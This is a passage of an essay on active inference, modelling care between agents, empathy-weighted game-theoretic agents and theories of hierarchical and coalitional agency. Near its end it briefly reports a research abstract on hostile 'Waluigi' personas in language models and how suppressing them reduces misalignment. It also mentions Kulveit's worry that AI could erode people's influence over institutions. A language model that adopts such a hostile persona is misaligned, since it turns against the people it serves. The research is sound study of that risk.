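Kulveit presents this as a guess, but it is at least an attempt to explain something that expected utility theory takes as given, so the objection doesn't favour that theory. As an explanation of care, though, it is incomplete. His examples of what evolution might have fixed include food, mating and bodily safety, and the jacket matters only as a means of staying warm. If a parent learned in the same way to want her baby fed, the baby's meal might matter to her only as a means of keeping something else at its preferred level, such as her own calm. Evolution may instead have fixed some preferences about babies directly. A preference learned as a means might also outlast its original purpose, since Kulveit allows that adult goals can be connected only very indirectly to what evolution fixed. The mathematics is the same in all three cases.

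### Goals treated as beliefs

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. If I believe there is milk in the fridge and there isn't, I should change my belief, but if I want milk and there isn't any, I should go to the shop. A theory that treats both as predictions seems to lose this distinction.

Filan asks why a man who predicts that he will see his hand holding a cup doesn't reduce his error by looking at a photograph of exactly that. Kulveit replies that a still picture wouldn't fool someone with a good model of the world, but that a better illusion might. In the rubber hand experiments, an assistant strokes a visible rubber hand and the person's own hidden hand at the same time, and people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

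Kulveit places the difference between perceiving and acting at the edge of the body. If muscles only sent signals about how contracted they were, the brain would predict those signals as it predicts signals from the eyes. If the muscles also responded to a prediction by contracting a little more, they would be acting, although nothing deeper in the brain would have changed.

If this is right, people should find it hard to separate their hopes from their expectations. Kulveit thinks they do, and that this may explain many of the biases psychologists have listed. For example, someone who hopes to meet a friend is more likely to mistake a stranger for that friend.

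This would be a serious fault in a carer, because wanting the baby to be fed would make her less likely to notice that it isn't. Suppose the parent who hears a loud cry confuses her preference with her belief, and starts from a 0.1 chance that the baby is hungry instead of 0.6. The cry then raises that chance to only about 0.23, when it should be 0.8.

Recent versions of the theory avoid this by separating goals from beliefs. Millidge and colleagues propose that an agent should use an accurate model for prediction and a second model, biased towards its goals, for evaluating plans. Champion and colleagues treat preferences as a separate target distribution rather than as part of the generative model. This answers the objection, but it makes active inference look more like expected utility theory, which also separates beliefs from preferences. It also gives up part of the original idea that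 a single process of prediction could account for both.

### A theory that may fit anything

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* describes active inference as universal, in the sense that any program that learns from rewards and meets the theory's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some generative model and some preferences. The main assumption is that a detailed enough description of the surroundings determines what the agent does. The paper says this is always true of agents that obey classical mechanics.

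One objection is that a theory with so few exceptions rules out very little. Utility theory faced the same objection in the case of the polite guest and her cake. If an observer may choose any model and any preference prior after seeing what an agent does, we learn little from being told that the agent minimised expected free energy. Kulveit is sympathetic to the theory but unsure whether the attempt to explain all living things through free energy goes too far. He compares the theory's present state to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists had several formulations and didn't know which were equivalent.

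Supporters can answer that the general principle is a framework for building models, and that the models are testable. If we fix a parent's preference prior at 0.9 before watching her, the standard formula predicts that she will turn down a guaranteed meal for the baby. If she accepts it, that model is wrong. This is a reasonable defence of particular models, but their success would support the principle only if rival theories couldn't have fitted the same behaviour as easily.

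### Using active inference to define agency

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose using the theory to define agency in AI systems. They think existing definitions rely too much on autonomy and pursuing goals. Instead, they require that a system's actions come from its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), follow sensibly from its model of the world (rationality), and be traceable to those internal states (explainability). An active inference agent has all three properties by design, since an observer can read its beliefs, its preferences and the score it gave each plan.

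They measure degrees of agency with empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choice of action can influence what it will observe. They calculate it for a version of the T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, right or to the cue, and can't leave an arm after entering it.

| Where the agent is | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment |
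|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| In an arm | 1 | 0 bits |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right count as one action, because each gives an even chance of cheese or shock. At the cue, the agent learns where the cheese is, so all three actions have different expected results. Wilson and colleagues' agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that going to the cue will help it find the cheese, but it goes there anyway because it values the information.

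The paper describes the three scores as low, intermediate and high agency, and draws conclusions about governing AI. It suggests that systems with no agency respond only to physical constraints, while people will need to shape the preferences of highly agentic systems.

A maze with three moves is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The scores also seem to measure the agent's situation more than the agent, since the same program gets all three scores depending on where it is in the maze. Similarly, a person locked in a cell has fewer options but hasn't become a different kind of thing. The scores depend on how one describes the maze, too. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version, which also records the agent's position, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. They add that if one counted only the actions the agent would choose, given its preferences,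 an agent that loved cheese would always score zero.

Their account of autonomy raises a problem for care. They write that an action on behalf of another person isn't fully autonomous, because it conforms to that person's mental states and not to the agent's own. This may be true of a clerk who fills in a form as instructed. But a parent who gets up at night to feed her baby is acting on her own belief that the baby is hungry and her preference that it be fed, as their definition of intentionality requires.

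## Active inference agents that model other agents

A parent can want her baby to be fed without treating the baby as an agent, much as she could want a houseplant to be watered. But an older child has plans of his own, so what she should do often depends on what he will do next and what he is hoping for. Several research groups have built active inference agents that represent other agents. Some of these agents only predict each other, and some also share a goal. In one study, the agents give weight to each other's payoffs even when these conflict with their own.

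### A weight on someone else's expected free energy

Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, score each action by

*G*(social) = (1 − λ) × *G*(self) + λ × *G*(other)

Here *G*(self) is the agent's own expected free energy and *G*(other) is its estimate of its partner's. The agent calculates both for each action it could take, using its prediction of what its partner will do. The weight λ, called the empathy parameter, runs from 0 for an agent that considers only itself to 1 for an agent that considers only its partner. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest weighted total.

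They tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two agents decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent's expected free energy in this game is the negative of its expected payoff.

The agent doesn't know at first how its partner plays, so it considers many types of partner. These differ in how inclined they are to cooperate, how much they reciprocate, how consistently they act, and how much they value others' payoffs. After each round, the agent assigns more probability to the types that best fit the partner's move. Suppose it starts with two equally likely types, one that cooperates nine times in ten and one that cooperates two times in ten. After one cooperative move, the first type has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2),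 or about 0.82. After two, its probability is about 0.95. The agent's formula for choosing actions also includes a bonus for those that should reveal more about the partner.

Albarracin and colleagues describe their agent as inferring other people's preferences, but it already knows its partner's payoffs, so it never has to find out what would be good for the partner. It does learn about the partner's habits and concern for others.

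To separate prediction from concern, they compared three kinds of agent.

| Pair of identical agents | Both cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0% | 100% |
| λ = 0, with learning | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, with learning | 95% | 0% |

Better prediction alone produced no cooperation. When both agents learned and had the same λ, they both cooperated in about 20 per cent of rounds at a λ of 0.3, 53 per cent at 0.4, 83 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.7. Learning made a small difference near the middle of this range. When an agent with a λ of 0.4 had a partner with a λ of 0.7, both cooperated in 53 per cent of rounds if the first agent learned and 47 per cent if it didn't.

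However, cooperation in this game is weak evidence of concern. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was 0.3 with a partner that simply copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95 per cent when it looked two rounds ahead. Its concern for its partner was the same in both cases, but looking further ahead let it predict that cooperating would benefit it.

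Defection is equally hard to interpret. Agents that gave their partner's payoff a negative weight, and so wanted the partner to lose, defected in every round. When two purely selfish agents played each other, both defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds, so an observer couldn't have told whether an agent was defecting out of spite or out of indifference to its partner.

### Exploitation and unreturned care

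When an agent with a λ of 0.6 was paired with a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and the partner earned about five points more per round. Learning didn't prevent this. The agent still cooperated with a partner that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

The payoffs explain why. Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates, and suppose the agent looks only one round ahead. Subtracting the weighted payoff of defecting from that of cooperating gives

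advantage of cooperating = 5λ − 1 − *q*

The agent should cooperate when λ is above 0.4 if its partner is certain to cooperate, and when λ is above 0.2 if its partner is certain to defect. The thresholds differ because an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up two points and the partner gains three, whereas an agent that cooperates with a defector gives up one point and the partner gains four. An agent with a λ of 0.3 should therefore cooperate with partners it expects to defect and defect against partners it expects to cooperate.

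Albarracin and colleagues regard the agent's generosity towards defectors as a weakness. They suggest that future agents could lower λ when a partner shows little concern in return. That would help against cheats, but it would also make a parent care less about her baby, since babies show little concern for their parents. A parent who gives up one point so that her baby can gain four, and gets nothing back, is doing what the exploited agent does.

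A parent's sacrifice presumably seems right because the baby needs help and can't do anything in return, whereas the cheat could cooperate and chooses not to. The weight λ doesn't represent this difference. It also can't describe someone who still cares about a cheat but refuses to be cheated, such as a mother who wants her son to do well but has stopped lending him money. Lowering λ would make her stop lending, but only by making her care less about him.

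### Separate beliefs about each player

Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, study agents that give no weight to anyone else's payoff. Each agent knows its own payoffs but not the other players'. It keeps a separate estimate of how likely each other player is to cooperate, and can carry these estimates over when the game changes. Albarracin and colleagues' agents instead track the joint result of each round.

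The experimenters varied the number of players and the rules. Each run began with 500 rounds of Chicken, a game in which a player does best by defecting while everyone else cooperates, but two defectors do very badly. The payoffs then changed over ten rounds to those of a Stag Hunt, which lasted for most of the remaining 500 rounds. In a Stag Hunt, players do best if they all hunt the stag. But anyone who hunts it without enough help gets the lowest payoff, so it is safer not to join.

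In one two-player run, the agents settled into a pattern in Chicken where one defected and the other gave way. When the game changed, they swapped roles. The defector had learned that its partner reliably cooperated, so it began to cooperate, while the partner had learned to expect defection, so it began to defect. After a period of confusion, both cooperated. Each agent had accurately modeled the other's habits, but those habits suited the old game. An agent that knew its partner's payoffs could have foreseen that the new game would give the partner reasons to act differently.

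Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also added up the agents' expected free energies to measure how well the group was doing. Each agent minimised its own, but this did not always minimise the total. In three-player Chicken, one player ended up defecting while the other two cooperated. The defector gets 4 and the others get 2 each, for a total of 8, whereas all three would get 3 each, for a total of 9, if everyone cooperated. The players stay in this outcome because none of them can gain by changing alone.

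The three-player Stag Hunt had several versions, each run 50 times. All three players cooperated in every run when two hunters were enough to catch the stag, but nobody cooperated in any run when all three were needed. Reducing the reward for staying out while others hunted led to cooperation in only a minority of runs. It worked better to start with the version that needed two hunters and then switch to the one that needed three. By then the players had learned to expect cooperation, and they were more likely to continue cooperating.

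Concern for the others might also have helped. In the two-player version, both players get 4 if they hunt together and 2 if neither hunts. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. A selfish player should hunt if the chance that her partner will hunt is above one half. If she gives her partner's payoff half the weight of her own, that threshold falls to one sixth, because staying away would leave a willing partner with 1 instead of 4. Caring about each other didn't help the brother and sister trying to meet for lunch in this way, because missing each other was equally bad for both.

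### Finding one's way by watching a partner

*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulates two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. The agents don't know where they are and must infer it from a chemical signal that is stronger near the middle of their world. One agent's sensor picks up the signal with a probability of up to 0.99, and the other's with a probability of only 0.05. Each agent has two targets, one that both share and one that is private.

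Kaufmann and colleagues varied two abilities. The first, which they call theory of mind, lets the weak agent learn from its partner. The weak agent can see how far away its partner is and which way the partner last moved, and it knows which places the partner wants to reach. If the partner has stopped ten cells to the left, it has probably found a target, so the weak agent is probably ten cells to the right of one. The second ability, goal alignment, makes both agents ignore their private targets. The researchers ran each combination 180 times from different starting points.

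| Model | Theory of mind | Goal alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | The weak agent does much worse than the strong one |
| 2 | Yes | No | The weak agent improves, but the group doesn't |
| 3 | No | Yes | The group improves, but the weak agent is slower than in model 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | The weak agent and the group both improve |

The two abilities work well together because a partner with two targets is hard to interpret. When the partner stops, it could be at either target. If it has only one target, the weak agent can tell where the partner must be when it stops.

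The improvement in the group's score is less impressive than it looks, because the score depends on how close the agents get to the shared target. Agents that give up their private targets therefore do better almost by definition. Kaufmann and colleagues chose the shared target and switched off the private ones themselves, though they say that alignment arises from the agents' own interactions and not from incentives imposed on them. They leave it to later work to explain how agents might come to share goals.

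Neither agent helps the other. The weak agent studies its partner to work out its own location, and nothing it can do would bring its partner closer to food. Agents in models 3 and 4 also give up something they wanted, but the scores don't count this as a loss because they measure success by an agent's distance from the nearest target.

### Adding free energies and adding utilities

To see what active inference contributes, suppose an agent knows exactly what its partner wants and has nothing left to learn. In Albarracin and colleagues' game, the bonus for information then disappears, and minimising *G*(social) is the same as maximising

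(1 − λ) × (own expected payoff) + λ × (partner's expected payoff)

This is a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. An agent that maximised it with the same tendency to make mistakes would play the prisoner's dilemma in exactly the same way.

The two approaches differ if we use the full formula for expected free energy, with preference priors instead of payoffs. Suppose a parent's own prior gives a probability of 0.8 to staying in bed and 0.2 to getting up. Her baby's gives 0.9 to her getting up and 0.1 to her staying in bed. She weights the two equally and can observe the result perfectly, so there is no ambiguity. Her score for a plan is then

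*G*(social) = −(expected average of the two log preferences) − (entropy of the outcome)

| Plan | Expected average log preference | Entropy | *G*(social) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get up | −0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Stay in bed | −1.26 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Leave it to chance, with a 0.6 chance of getting up | −1.02 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

If log preferences were utilities, a parent who maximised the weighted sum of her own and her baby's would get up. The active inference parent would rather leave it to chance, because adding the two scores does not shrink the entropy term. She would do this even if she and the baby wanted the same thing, just as a single agent would. Sharper preferences would make her act more like the utility maximiser.

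Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show the same split in their model. The part of the score that reflects an agent's goals equals its expected utility, and the rest rewards the agent for actions whose results it can't predict. They interpret this second part as a reward for learning, but an agent can receive it even when there is nothing to learn. If a player knows that her partner decides by tossing a coin, she can't predict the next toss, so the formula still rewards her for seeing it.

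Albarracin and colleagues accept that other kinds of agent would behave much like theirs if those agents also separated predicting a partner from valuing the partner's payoffs. In their view, active inference adds a single measure, expected free energy, for the agent's own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of information, so the agent can trade them off directly. They think a designer using reinforcement learning would have to add curiosity and concern for others separately.

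This advantage seems small, since Albarracin and colleagues also added λ themselves and chose its value. They acknowledge that their model can't explain where concern for others comes from.

Preference priors put everyone on the same scale, but this doesn't solve the problem of comparing one person's good with another's. Suppose Alice's prior gives a probability of 0.999 to her getting the last cake, and Bob's gives 0.9 to his getting it. Giving it to Alice instead of Bob raises her log preference by 6.9 and lowers his by 2.2, so weighting the two changes equally favours Alice. But these numbers measure how sharp each person's preference is, and it isn't clear that someone with a sharper preference would benefit more.

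The bonus for information doesn't depend on λ, so an agent with no concern for its partner is as curious about the partner as a completely unselfish one. This curiosity could be harmful, since an agent could learn a lot about a friend by betraying him to see whether he forgives. Albarracin and colleagues haven't yet tested how much the bonus affects their results. It should matter little when both players move at once and the agent looks one round ahead, because the agent will see the same move from its partner whatever it does.

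There may be a more interesting benefit that their experiments don't include. If *G*(other) were the partner's full expected free energy, it would cover what the partner stands to learn. A father who gave weight to his daughter's expected free energy would want her to find out how a clock works, even if she never had any use for the knowledge. A utility function could include her curiosity too, but someone would have to think to add it.

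### Sharing a goal and caring about a person

Suppose a woman is training for a marathon. A burglar who has watched her house can predict that she will be out at six every morning. Her running partner shares her goal, and they encourage each other. Her father finds running dull, but he drives her to the race because it matters to her. If she gives up running and takes up painting, the burglar will update his prediction and the running partner may look for someone else. Her father will support her painting instead, for example by asking what brushes she needs.

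One way to distinguish caring about another agent from predicting it or sharing its goal is to change what the other agent wants and see whether the first agent's aims change too. Selfish agents that learn about their partners would adjust their predictions, but only to serve themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues' aligned agents would each keep heading for the shared target if the other wanted to go elsewhere.

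Albarracin and colleagues' agents come closest to the father. If the partner's payoffs changed, the term *G*(other) would change with them, and so might the agent's choice. The partner's goals can differ from the agent's own, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does best when only the other cooperates. This is an advance on a preference prior that specifies only "she is fed", which would stay the same whatever the child came to want.

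However, the agent takes its partner's payoffs as given, so someone would have to tell it about the change. The father has to notice for himself that his daughter has lost interest in running, and he may get it wrong. Albarracin and colleagues' agents understand others by reusing the structure of their own model, as people do when they put themselves in someone else's place. A sociable father who does this might bring friends along to cheer up a daughter who wants to be left alone. The model allows a partner to have different habits, but the experiments don't test whether an agent can discover that a partner wants something different. The model also treats a partner's payoffs as her good, so it can't represent a partner who is wrong about her own good.

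### Shared beliefs and narratives

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) proposes networks of people and machines that pool their beliefs. In its example, someone locked in a dark room feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. With five friends in the room, each reporting what they feel, everyone reaches this conclusion much sooner.

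Suppose the friends start with odds of 9 to 1 against an elephant, and each feels something that is three times as likely if an elephant is there. Six independent reports multiply the odds by 3 six times, making them 81 to 1 in favour. One person would need six separate touches to become as confident. But if five of the friends only repeat what the first one said, the odds should still be 3 to 1 against. Kaufmann and colleagues warn of a similar mistake, in which a weak agent relies too heavily on a partner that is overconfident about where it is going.

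Pooling beliefs also requires common concepts, since a report of a trunk is no use to someone who doesn't know what a trunk is. Friston and colleagues describe this as sharing all or part of a generative model. They add that shared models provide shared narratives, from which shared goals emerge.

The step from shared beliefs to shared goals is doubtful. In active inference, preferences are part of the generative model, so people can share part of a model without sharing goals. The friends may all believe there is an elephant while one wants to photograph it and another wants to get out. Even identical models don't guarantee a common goal. Two children who each have a strong prior for "I get the cake" have matching models but conflicting goals.

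Friston and colleagues also argue that agents who think alike make the world more predictable for each other. Predictability can help a carer, but it isn't always good for the person who becomes predictable. A mother could learn to predict her son by listening to him, or she could forbid him to do anything unexpected. Parents who help their children pursue goals of their own, as Gopnik describes, probably make their own lives less predictable.

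The paper uses the term "sympathetic intelligence" for the ability to take another's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to act together. This is very different from Sen's sympathy, in which another person's good raises one's own welfare. For example, a good poker player can take an opponent's perspective to win his money.

Friston and colleagues want such networks to protect people's individuality, and they warn against relationships like those between predators and prey. They value individuals partly because each person has had a unique life and so knows something nobody else does. This is a good reason to listen to people who have something new to say, but a weaker reason to protect those who don't. For example, a man with dementia may tell the same story every day, and his daughter may know every word of it but still visit because he enjoys telling it.

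## Agents made of other agents: hierarchical and coalitional agency

The man with dementia and the daughter who visits him are separate agents, as were nearly all the carers and partners in the models so far. But a family or a company can also act as a single agent, and some researchers describe a person's conflicting desires as smaller agents within that person. Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo both want a theory that covers all these cases, where the larger agent is called a superagent and its parts are called subagents. To be useful for an account of care, the theory must be able to distinguish a superagent that treats its subagents well from one that treats them badly.

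### What Kulveit asks for

*Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit's edited conversation with the language model Claude, uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as a superagent. A group is a superagent if treating it as an agent helps people predict what it will do. A company usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre doesn't. A superagent needn't be powerful. A university's tea appreciation society may have a little agency of its own, though any of its members can do far more.

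Kulveit wants wholes and parts to be the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory still applies when several wholes make up something larger. These objects must represent beliefs and goals, not just actions. The theory must also let the levels disagree and have goals about each other. For example, a company's official view may be that its product is safe while its engineers disagree, and the company may have the goal of making its engineers more loyal.

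His example of a bad relation between levels is a cult. He told Filan that cult members lose some of their agency to the group, but that this is hard to express in terms of utility because they approve of what they are doing. Suppose a woman gets a utility of 10 from an afternoon of painting and 2 from an afternoon of recruiting for the cult. After a year of meetings, the numbers have swapped, and she spends her afternoons recruiting. She still gets 10 from each afternoon, so adding up the members' utilities shows no loss.

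Judged by her old preferences, the change is a loss of 8, but by that test, good changes count as losses too. A girl who gives up television for the violin because of an inspiring teacher has also lost something by her old preferences. Kulveit therefore wants the theory to describe how values change and which ways of changing them are fair. He contrasts the cult with a family that works well, whose members can do more because they belong to it. He doesn't say how to measure this. The opposite problem can also occur, when the parts take so much agency that the whole falls apart.

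### Kindness when the parts are no longer useful

Kulveit's most ambitious hope is for a formalism that can express kindness, in roughly the sense of the advice "be kind to yourself". As with the parent who either suppresses her wish to rest or comes to terms with it, behaviour alone doesn't show how a person has treated the losing desire. Kulveit points out that one well-known proposal for handling such conflicts, coherent extrapolated volition, has no equations. (The proposal, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.)

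Kulveit wants this for a practical reason. He thinks companies and states treat people well partly because they need human brains to function, which gives people bargaining power. If computers took over most of that thinking, the institutions might carry on much as before while individual people lost their influence. He compares this to countries that rely on oil or diamonds for income, which he expects to be less democratic on average because their governments depend less on their citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that he expects only a correlation, and that countries that had decent institutions before their resource wealth may keep them.

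The comparison suggests testing a whole's kindness by whether it would still treat its parts well if it no longer needed them. An experimenter could use the same test to find out whether a mouse feeds its companion out of generosity or because it expects something in return. Nobody can run the experiment on a company or a state in advance, which is one reason to want a theory.

### What existing theories leave out

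Game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries. In the dialogue, Claude lists the problems with using it for a whole agent and its parts. Players, coalitions and games are usually different kinds of mathematical object. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, has the same problem because a mechanism isn't an agent. Kulveit makes a similar complaint about theories of voting, which start with agents and produce something like a contract.

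Harsanyi's theorem does better on this point, since the group has a utility function just as its members do. But the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, so the group can't have different beliefs from its members. It also describes the group's attitude to its members only by the weight given to each member's utility, and those weights could be the same in a cult as in a happy family.

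Kulveit also considered Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. The objects in that theory have possible actions but no goals, so the theory can't express a company's wish for loyal staff. Markets come closer, because traders set the prices and the prices affect the traders. But Kulveit thinks trading is too limited a way for the parts of an agent to interact. It leaves out deals made outside the market, which would change the result. He would also like to describe people who sabotage themselves, and he worries that faster thinkers would drive slower ones out of the market.

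He thinks active inference is the most promising starting point because it represents nearly everything as a belief. For example, a company's preference prior could cover what its employees believe. But in 2024 he told Filan that his group was still trying to invent the formalism and called the project a moonshot.

Some readers doubt that the project is worthwhile. One commenter on the dialogue thought that a single mind is a poor example of a group of agents, and that the idea of a mind as a group is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Filan wasn't sure he accepted that idea either. Another commenter warned that large systems in physics often follow different rules from their parts, so there may be no theory with the same rules at every level. These doubts are stronger for minds than for companies, whose parts are undoubtedly agents.

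The first commenter also thought that AI safety researchers rely too much on mathematics. Kulveit replied that instructions in ordinary language are less stable than mathematical ones. For example, a language model trained to find its reading "less surprising" might, with enough training, drift towards some odd idea of what "surprising" means. A designer could instead train the model to minimise a precisely defined distance between two probability distributions.

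### Two players who don't make one agent

A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue offered a toy model of when a group counts as an agent. In this model, a decision shows intent if it is strictly better than every alternative under some utility function over outcomes and some belief about the world. The same test applies to a group if we treat its members' choices as one joint decision.

The example resembles the game of matching pennies. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they don't. Each can choose heads, choose tails, or toss the coin. Suppose both toss.

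If Anna's belief about Ben doesn't depend on what she does, tossing can't be her single best choice, because its value is the average of the values of heads and tails. But suppose she thinks Ben can read her face.

| Anna's choice | What she expects Ben to show | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Toss the coin | Either | 1/2 |

Tossing is now clearly best, so we can say she intends it. Ben may have the same worry about Anna, in which case he intends to toss too.

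The two can also be treated as one agent with nine joint decisions. If both toss, each of the four possible results has a probability of one quarter, so the decision is worth the average of the four results' utilities. At least one result must be worth as much as that average, and the pair could get it for certain by choosing those two faces. Both tossing can therefore never be the single best joint decision, so the pair has no intent when both toss. If both choose heads, the pair does have intent, because a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else makes that decision worth 1 and every other decision worth at most one half.

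This seems right for Anna and Ben, who are opponents. But two strangers who both happened to choose heads would also pass, so the test is too easy to pass when nothing is random. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic.

The test also assumes expected utility theory, which has a well-known difficulty with fairness. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for a cake because they both want to be fair, they surely intend to toss it, yet they don't meet the test for joint intent. For an active inference agent with a preference prior of one quarter for each of four results, the single best plan would be to toss the coin twice. So whether the pair is an agent depends on which theory of agency one starts from. The model also doesn't represent what a pair might want for its members.

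### Pooling probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to what Kulveit asked for. It represents an agent as a probability distribution and combines several agents into one. The combined agent is also a distribution, so it could become part of a larger agent.

The paper draws on two ways of combining distributions. Linear pooling averages them. Logarithmic pooling raises each subagent's probabilities to a power that represents its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add to one. Suppose a man can't decide what to have for dinner, and we describe him as two subagents with equal weight.

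| | Curry | Pasta | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Second subagent | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Linear pool | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Logarithmic pooling favours fish because neither subagent gives it a low probability. Multiplying expected utilities favours compromise for much the same reason.

Both rules take the subagents' distributions as given, which causes trouble if the subagents can misreport them. Under the logarithmic pool, for example, the first subagent can almost veto pasta, the other subagent's favourite, with a small exaggeration. If it claims a probability of 0.001 for pasta and moves the rest to fish, the pool gives pasta only about 0.04.

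The abstract, on the website of the AI alignment mentoring programme MATS, also applies the theory to language models. When people bring out a kind persona in a model ("Luigi"), they also create a hostile counterpart ("Waluigi"). According to the abstract, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing Luigi alone. The result concerns the mathematical model and holds at least for small changes. It also supports suppressing a part of an agent, which Kulveit contrasts with kindness. Suppression may be the right way to treat a hostile persona, but a reduction in misalignment measures only how the whole agent behaves.

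### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo calls his proposal coalitional agency. He avoids the word "hierarchical" because a hierarchy might have three levels that do three different things, whereas a coalition usually divides into smaller coalitions. He acknowledges that the broad idea is old. In 1986, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simpler agents.

Ngo objects that active inference lets agents compete with each other but assumes that the goals within an agent cooperate. He thinks the main obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same mind. For example, someone who wants to write in the evenings may hide the television remote because part of him would rather watch a film. Ngo describes a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller the subagents, which can range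 from a wish about a single object to a whole ideology.

An earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, assumes that subagents are aware of their situation. It acknowledges that this is speculative, but argues that people's inner conflicts are hard to describe otherwise. This supports the assumption somewhat for people, but less for other systems.

Ngo approaches coalitions from two directions. The first starts with utility maximisers, such as Alice and Bob, who don't trust each other enough to merge into a single maximiser. He suggests they agree on an incentive-compatible decision procedure, one in which each does best by being honest and following the rules. For example, each could take charge of certain decisions, or they could vote. Bargaining over procedures is easier than bargaining over every outcome, since nobody can list all the decisions they will ever face.

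His best-known example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose half a cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 8 and the vanilla half at 2, while Bob values each at 5. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, she gets 5 whichever Bob takes, and Bob gets at least 5.

Neither has to trust the other, but being open about one's tastes doesn't always help. If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can add a sliver of chocolate to the vanilla half. Bob then takes that piece, and she gets nearly 8. Bob still gets slightly more than half by his own standards.

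A commenter compared this to good self-therapy, in which the part of a person that runs the session can suggest changes to the other parts but can't impose them. This is close to the treatment Kulveit hopes for.

Procedures have no beliefs or goals, so a group that follows one may not look like an agent. Ngo therefore also works from the other direction, starting with an active inference agent and changing how it combines its subagents' predictions, plans and values.

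### Beliefs from a prediction market

The parent who wakes at two in the morning could have one subagent concerned with the baby and another with sleep. Suppose the first thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the baby is hungry and the second thinks 0.2, so their average is 0.4. If the first subagent wants the average to match its own estimate of 0.6, it should pretend to be certain and report 1, since (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

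Ngo proposes that the subagents bet instead. Suppose they trade a contract that pays 1 if the baby is hungry, and its price is 0.4. The first subagent, which puts the probability at 0.6, expects to gain 0.2 on each contract it buys at that price. If it kept buying until the price reached 0.9 to look certain, it would expect to lose 0.3 on each contract it bought at that price. Subagents can also specialise in what they know best and make money by correcting inconsistent prices.

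The bets pay out only if the parent finds out whether the baby was hungry. If she stays in bed and the crying stops, she may never know. The subagent concerned with sleep also has a reason to keep the price low, because a low price keeps her in bed. It might accept a small loss on its bets for a night's rest.

### Actions from an auction

Ngo doesn't use the same market to choose actions, because carrying out a complicated plan requires coordinating every part of it, while someone who expects the plan to happen can profit by predicting any part. One plan therefore needs control of everything at once. He suspects that choosing a plan by its expected free energy would tempt subagents to overstate the value of their own plans, though he says he is confused about how that calculation works.

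He suggests an auction instead, based on a theory of limited reasoners by Abram Demski, Caspar Oesterheld and others. The highest-bidding subagent pays its bid, carries out its plan, and receives the resulting reward. Suppose feeding the baby brings a reward of 6 and staying in bed brings 4. Each subagent starts with 10, and the sleep subagent exaggerates by bidding 7.

| Night | Sleep subagent's money | Its bid | Baby subagent's bid | Winner's reward | Winner's gain |
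|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The exaggeration works for two nights. By the third, the sleep subagent can't afford to bid more than 4, and the better plan wins.

The auction discourages overbidding but not underbidding. The baby subagent could try to increase its profit by bidding only 3, but if that were too low, the baby would stay hungry. The standard remedy is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. A subagent then does best by bidding exactly what its plan is worth to it.

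Filan pointed out that in the original theory every subagent receives regular payments, so even one that has had bad luck a million times can eventually bid again. This would help with Kulveit's worry that weaker parts lose out in a market. But the payments are meant to help the whole agent make better decisions, and would be just as useful if nothing were good or bad for the subagents.

### Values from a random ballot

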